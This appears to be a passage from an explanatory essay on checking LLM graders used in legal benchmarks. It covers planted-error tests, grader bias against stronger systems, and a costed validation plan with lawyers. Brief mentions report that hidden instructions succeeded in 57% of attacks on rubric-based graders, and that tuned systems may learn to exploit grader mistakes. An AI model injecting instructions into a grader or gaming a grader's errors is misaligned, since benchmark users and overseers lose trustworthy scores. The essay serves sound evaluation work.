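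A good test also needs correct answers that resemble the faulty ones, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* shows how to do this for citations to documents that are no longer in force, a familiar danger in law. The study used internet technical standards, whose publisher records which standard replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, the team wrote four answers:

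- one that wrongly cites the old standard
- one that correctly cites the new standard
- one that cites the old standard for a date when it was still in force
- one that cites a different old standard, which a later one amended but did not replace

An error counted as caught only if the grader said the cited standard had been replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 errors when it saw only the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, but it caught just one when it also saw an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also brought back some false alarms. An outdated reference answer or statute database could mislead a legal grader in the same way, so a planted-error test should include some outdated sources.

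Nagl suggests further tests for legal graders. Adding a hidden instruction to the grader should not raise an answer's score. In one study that Nagl cites, such instructions succeeded in 57% of attacks on rubric-based graders. A defensible alternative solution should keep its marks, and the grader should not deduct marks for an early mistake again in later steps that follow logically from it. Nagl found no study that had tested a legal grader on alternative solutions or on such follow-on mistakes.

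Someone has to check the planted errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that uses a model to create such tests. When the model altered 16 records of AI agents at work so that they would break the rubric, reviewers had to edit 14 of them. The original text may also contain errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) examined apparent false alarms and found 17 small errors that were already in the original court briefs, such as a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

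Planting errors in answers tests a grader only for faults that someone thought of. A grader that catches every made-up court judgment may still miss a subtle misreading of a contract clause, so a high catch rate can't replace a comparison with lawyers' grades on real answers.

### Testing again on the newest systems

A grader that scores older systems fairly can still score newer ones unfairly. Suppose it marks 100 yes-or-no legal questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. System A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets those 80 right and 15 more. The grader marks the extra right answers as wrong and accepts the wrong answers it shares with each system. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although A got 85 right and B got 95.

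Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every system correctly answers all the questions the grader does, plus some the grader gets wrong. Real systems fit this pattern less closely, and a rubric makes a grader rely less on its own answers. But Kim and colleagues found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions, where graders overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the errors separately for each combination of grader and system.

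Lawyers should mark answers from the final version of a system, especially if it has been heavily tuned, because training may have taught it to exploit the grader's mistakes. The grader can also change. Nagl cites a study in which updates to grading models shifted their severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Human grading becomes harder to repeat over time. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, warns that adding newer models eventually requires a completely new study because the original experts are no longer available. Benchmark teams can prepare by having each new group of lawyers re-mark some old answers, which shows whether the new group is stricter than earlier ones.

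### A validation plan for one benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 500 unpublished tasks like the café memo, each with about ten criteria. A system's score is the average share of criteria its answers satisfy. A developer has tuned a system on similar tasks, and the benchmark team wants to know whether the tuned version is really better than the original.

**Sample.** The team picks 100 of the 500 tasks at random and takes both versions' answers to each, 200 answers in total. The model grader marks the answers to all 500 tasks.

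Six lawyers mark the answers. All of them practise in the field, and none wrote the rubrics. Three of them mark each answer, so each lawyer marks 100. The same three mark both answers to a task, so a strict lawyer affects both versions equally.

**Blinding.** The lawyers don't know which version produced an answer, how the model grader marked it or what their colleagues thought of it. They see the two answers to a task on different days. After submitting their marks, they discuss any answers they marked very differently and may revise those marks, but the main analysis uses the original ones.

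The lawyers' majority decides each criterion. The team then computes a corrected score for each version and tests whether the gap between the grader's and the lawyers' scores (grader minus lawyers) is larger for the tuned version. Suppose that, across answers, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the gap has a standard deviation of 12. Each corrected score then has a standard error of √(20² / 400 + 12² / 100) = 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 from the lawyers alone. If the gaps for the two versions are independent, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between their average gaps. A pilot should check these assumptions, and the R software from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) can help adjust the sample size. The team also runs the alternative annotator test on each version separately.

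The grader grades 50 memos that each contain one planted error and 50 similar memos without one. If it catches all 50 errors, its true miss rate for errors of this kind is probably below 6%. Two more lawyers compare the versions' answers side by side without seeing the rubric.

Based on the median times in JudgmentBench, lawyers would need 47 hours for the marking, 8 for checking the planted-error memos and 6 for the side-by-side comparisons. At the roughly $200 an hour that JudgmentBench used to value lawyers' time, these 61 hours would cost about $12,000, or more if the documents were longer.

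Before the lawyers start, the team writes down its analysis and the result that would lead it to reject the grader. Afterwards it publishes:

- the raw and corrected scores of both versions, with intervals
- every lawyer's marks, without names, and how well the lawyers agreed
- the grader's exact version and instructions, and its wrongful passes and fails for each version
- the planted errors it missed and the sound memos it marked down
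- the results of the comparison without the rubric
- whether the developer trained against this grader, and how many variants it tried on the benchmark
- a few sample tasks with their rubrics, which the team then replaces

When a new system takes the lead, the lawyers have to mark a sample of its answers. If only the grader changes, the team can reuse the lawyers' existing marks and just needs the new grader to mark the same answers.
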